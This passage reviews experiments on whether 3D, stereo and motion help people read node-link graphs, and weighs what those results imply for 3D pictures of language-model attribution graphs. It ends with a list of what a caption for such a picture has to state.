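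The benefit depends heavily on depth cues. Stereo gives each eye a slightly different image, while motion makes near objects shift more than distant ones. Ware and Franck (1994), in *Viewing a graph in a virtual reality display*, found that people could take in three times as much information as in 2D when the display used stereo and followed their head movements, and that the motion helped more than the stereo. A related report, *Visualizing information nets in three dimensions* (Ware and Frank, 1994), found that the kind of motion hardly mattered. It helped people to turn the graph by hand, move their heads or watch the graph rotate automatically.

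Later experiments found a larger advantage, about tenfold over 2D in *Reevaluating Stereo and Motion Cues for Visualizing Graphs in Three Dimensions* (Ware and Mitchell, 2005). In their 2008 study, *Visualizing Graphs in Three Dimensions*, people had five seconds to decide whether the shortest path between two nodes had two edges or three. According to McGuffin and colleagues, people made the most errors with a flat graph or with a 3D graph that had neither stereo nor motion, and the fewest with a 3D graph that had both.

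A still image of a 3D graph loses most of what makes 3D useful. A video of the graph slowly rotating keeps the motion cue, which helps viewers see depth.

McGuffin and colleagues gave 2D a better chance by routing the lines in the flat graphs around the nodes and letting 34 people in virtual reality move and turn every graph by hand. Each graph had 70 nodes and 140 edges, and people had to find the length of the shortest path between two nodes. They still made fewer errors in 3D, as the researchers had predicted in a preregistered plan. Most of the rotation came from hand movements rather than head movements, and the researchers suggest that rotating a 3D graph could help people even without a headset.

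Some of this advantage may come from the layout. The shortest paths were straighter in 3D, averaging 1.40 times the length of a direct line, compared with 1.51 times in 2D. The researchers made the 2D graphs by projecting the 3D ones onto a plane and moving overlapping labels apart. A layout designed for 2D from the start might have done better.

On an ordinary screen, the evidence for 3D is weaker. In *Is Embodied Interaction Beneficial?*, Huang, Pfister and Yang (2023) had 20 students use a mouse to explore flat and 3D graphs. When asked to find the nodes connected to both highlighted nodes, the students were right 82.5 percent of the time in 3D and 62.5 percent in 2D. When asked to count triangles, they were right 32.5 percent of the time in 3D and 17.5 percent in 2D. Neither difference was statistically significant, but each student did only two trials per condition, so the study could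 easily have missed a real advantage. Students usually miscounted the triangles in both 2D and 3D, even though those graphs had only eight nodes.

Depth doesn't get rid of tangled lines either. Two lines that never touch in space can still seem to cross from where the viewer is standing. Zhang, Gröne and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Crossing Perception in 3D Graph Visualisation*, tested the effect of such apparent crossings on 28 people in virtual reality, using graphs with 80 nodes. People could move their heads only slightly, so they couldn't turn the graph to untangle it. These are the percentages of correct answers:

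| Task | Few apparent crossings | Many apparent crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Find the length of the shortest path | 67.0% | 43.8% |
| Count shared neighbours | 96.4% | 58.9% |
| Remember a highlighted path | 70.5% | 56.2% |

Larger depth gaps between crossing lines raised accuracy on the shortest-path task from 49.1 to 61.6 percent, but made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two tasks. Rotation can separate two lines that seem to cross, but it can also make others seem to cross. In a video, the maker chooses which crossings the viewer sees.

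All these graphs were much sparser than a typical attribution graph. Ware and Mitchell (2008) found that the best predictor of errors was the number of edges minus the number of nodes. For McGuffin and colleagues' graphs, that difference is 70. A pruned attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. With 300 nodes and 20,000 edges, the difference would be 19,700. The experiments support trying 3D for a small graph of boxes, but they can't show that anyone could trace a path through an attribution graph of that size.

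A 3D graph could keep tokens and layers on two axes and use the third only to separate nodes that would otherwise overlap. Viewers could still read each node's token and layer from its position, and might also get some of the benefit of 3D. None of these experiments tested that layout.

### Understanding or confidence

People tend to like 3D graphs whether or not they read them better. The students in Huang and colleagues' study ranked the 3D graphs on the ordinary screen as more effective and attractive than the flat ones, and found them less frustrating for two of the three tasks, although their times and accuracy didn't differ significantly. Joos and colleagues describe a study in which people using augmented reality on mobile devices were slower and less accurate than with a 2D version, but found augmented reality more exciting and motivating. In another study, an educational game about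 finding shortest paths was more engaging in augmented reality but taught people less.

*Show Me Your Best Side* (2025) asked 23 people to choose their favourite views of 3D graphs. It notes that people don't necessarily perform better with the views they prefer, so the best-looking view may not be the most readable. Someone making a video for social media has an obvious reason to pick the view that people like.

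These findings don't show that 3D graphs make people overconfident. A student may rank a display as more effective without being surer of any particular answer. The preference could also be correct if the study was too small to detect a real benefit. In some studies, people liked 3D and did better with it.

There is no direct evidence here about pictures of language models. Joos and colleagues, whose survey covers papers published up to November 2024, list four applications that show neural networks but no user study in that field. None of the experiments above tested whether viewers of a 3D picture form correct beliefs about what caused a model's answer. They tested whether people could read a graph, which people can do correctly even when the graph itself is wrong.

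Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show the same attribution graph to different groups as a flat diagram, a rotating 3D graph or a plain list of the strongest connections. They would ask each person which connection, if cut, would change the model's answer most, and how sure they were. They would then cut the connections in the model to see who was right. Comparing the groups would show whether the 3D graph made people more accurate or only more confident.

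### What a caption has to state

A viewer can't recover the maker's choices from the picture, so the caption has to state them:

- which model, prompt and answer the picture shows
- what the thickness and colour of a line measure, and what the maker held fixed when calculating them
- whether anybody has cut the thickest lines in the original model, and what happened
- how many nodes and edges the maker removed, by what rule, and how complete the remaining graph is
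- how many features each box contains, and who or what grouped them
- which axes have a meaning, and whether the order and speed of any movement come from the model

A caption can state most of this in a few lines. For a 3D drawing of the 55-node acronym graph with its features ungrouped, it could begin: "An 18-layer research model completes 'The International Advanced Security Group (IA' with 'SG'. Lines show direct effects in a replacement model, with attention held fixed. About 30 percent of the input to these 55 nodes comes from errors or from nodes not shown. The horizontal axis is token position, the vertical axis is the layer a feature reads from, and depth has no meaning."
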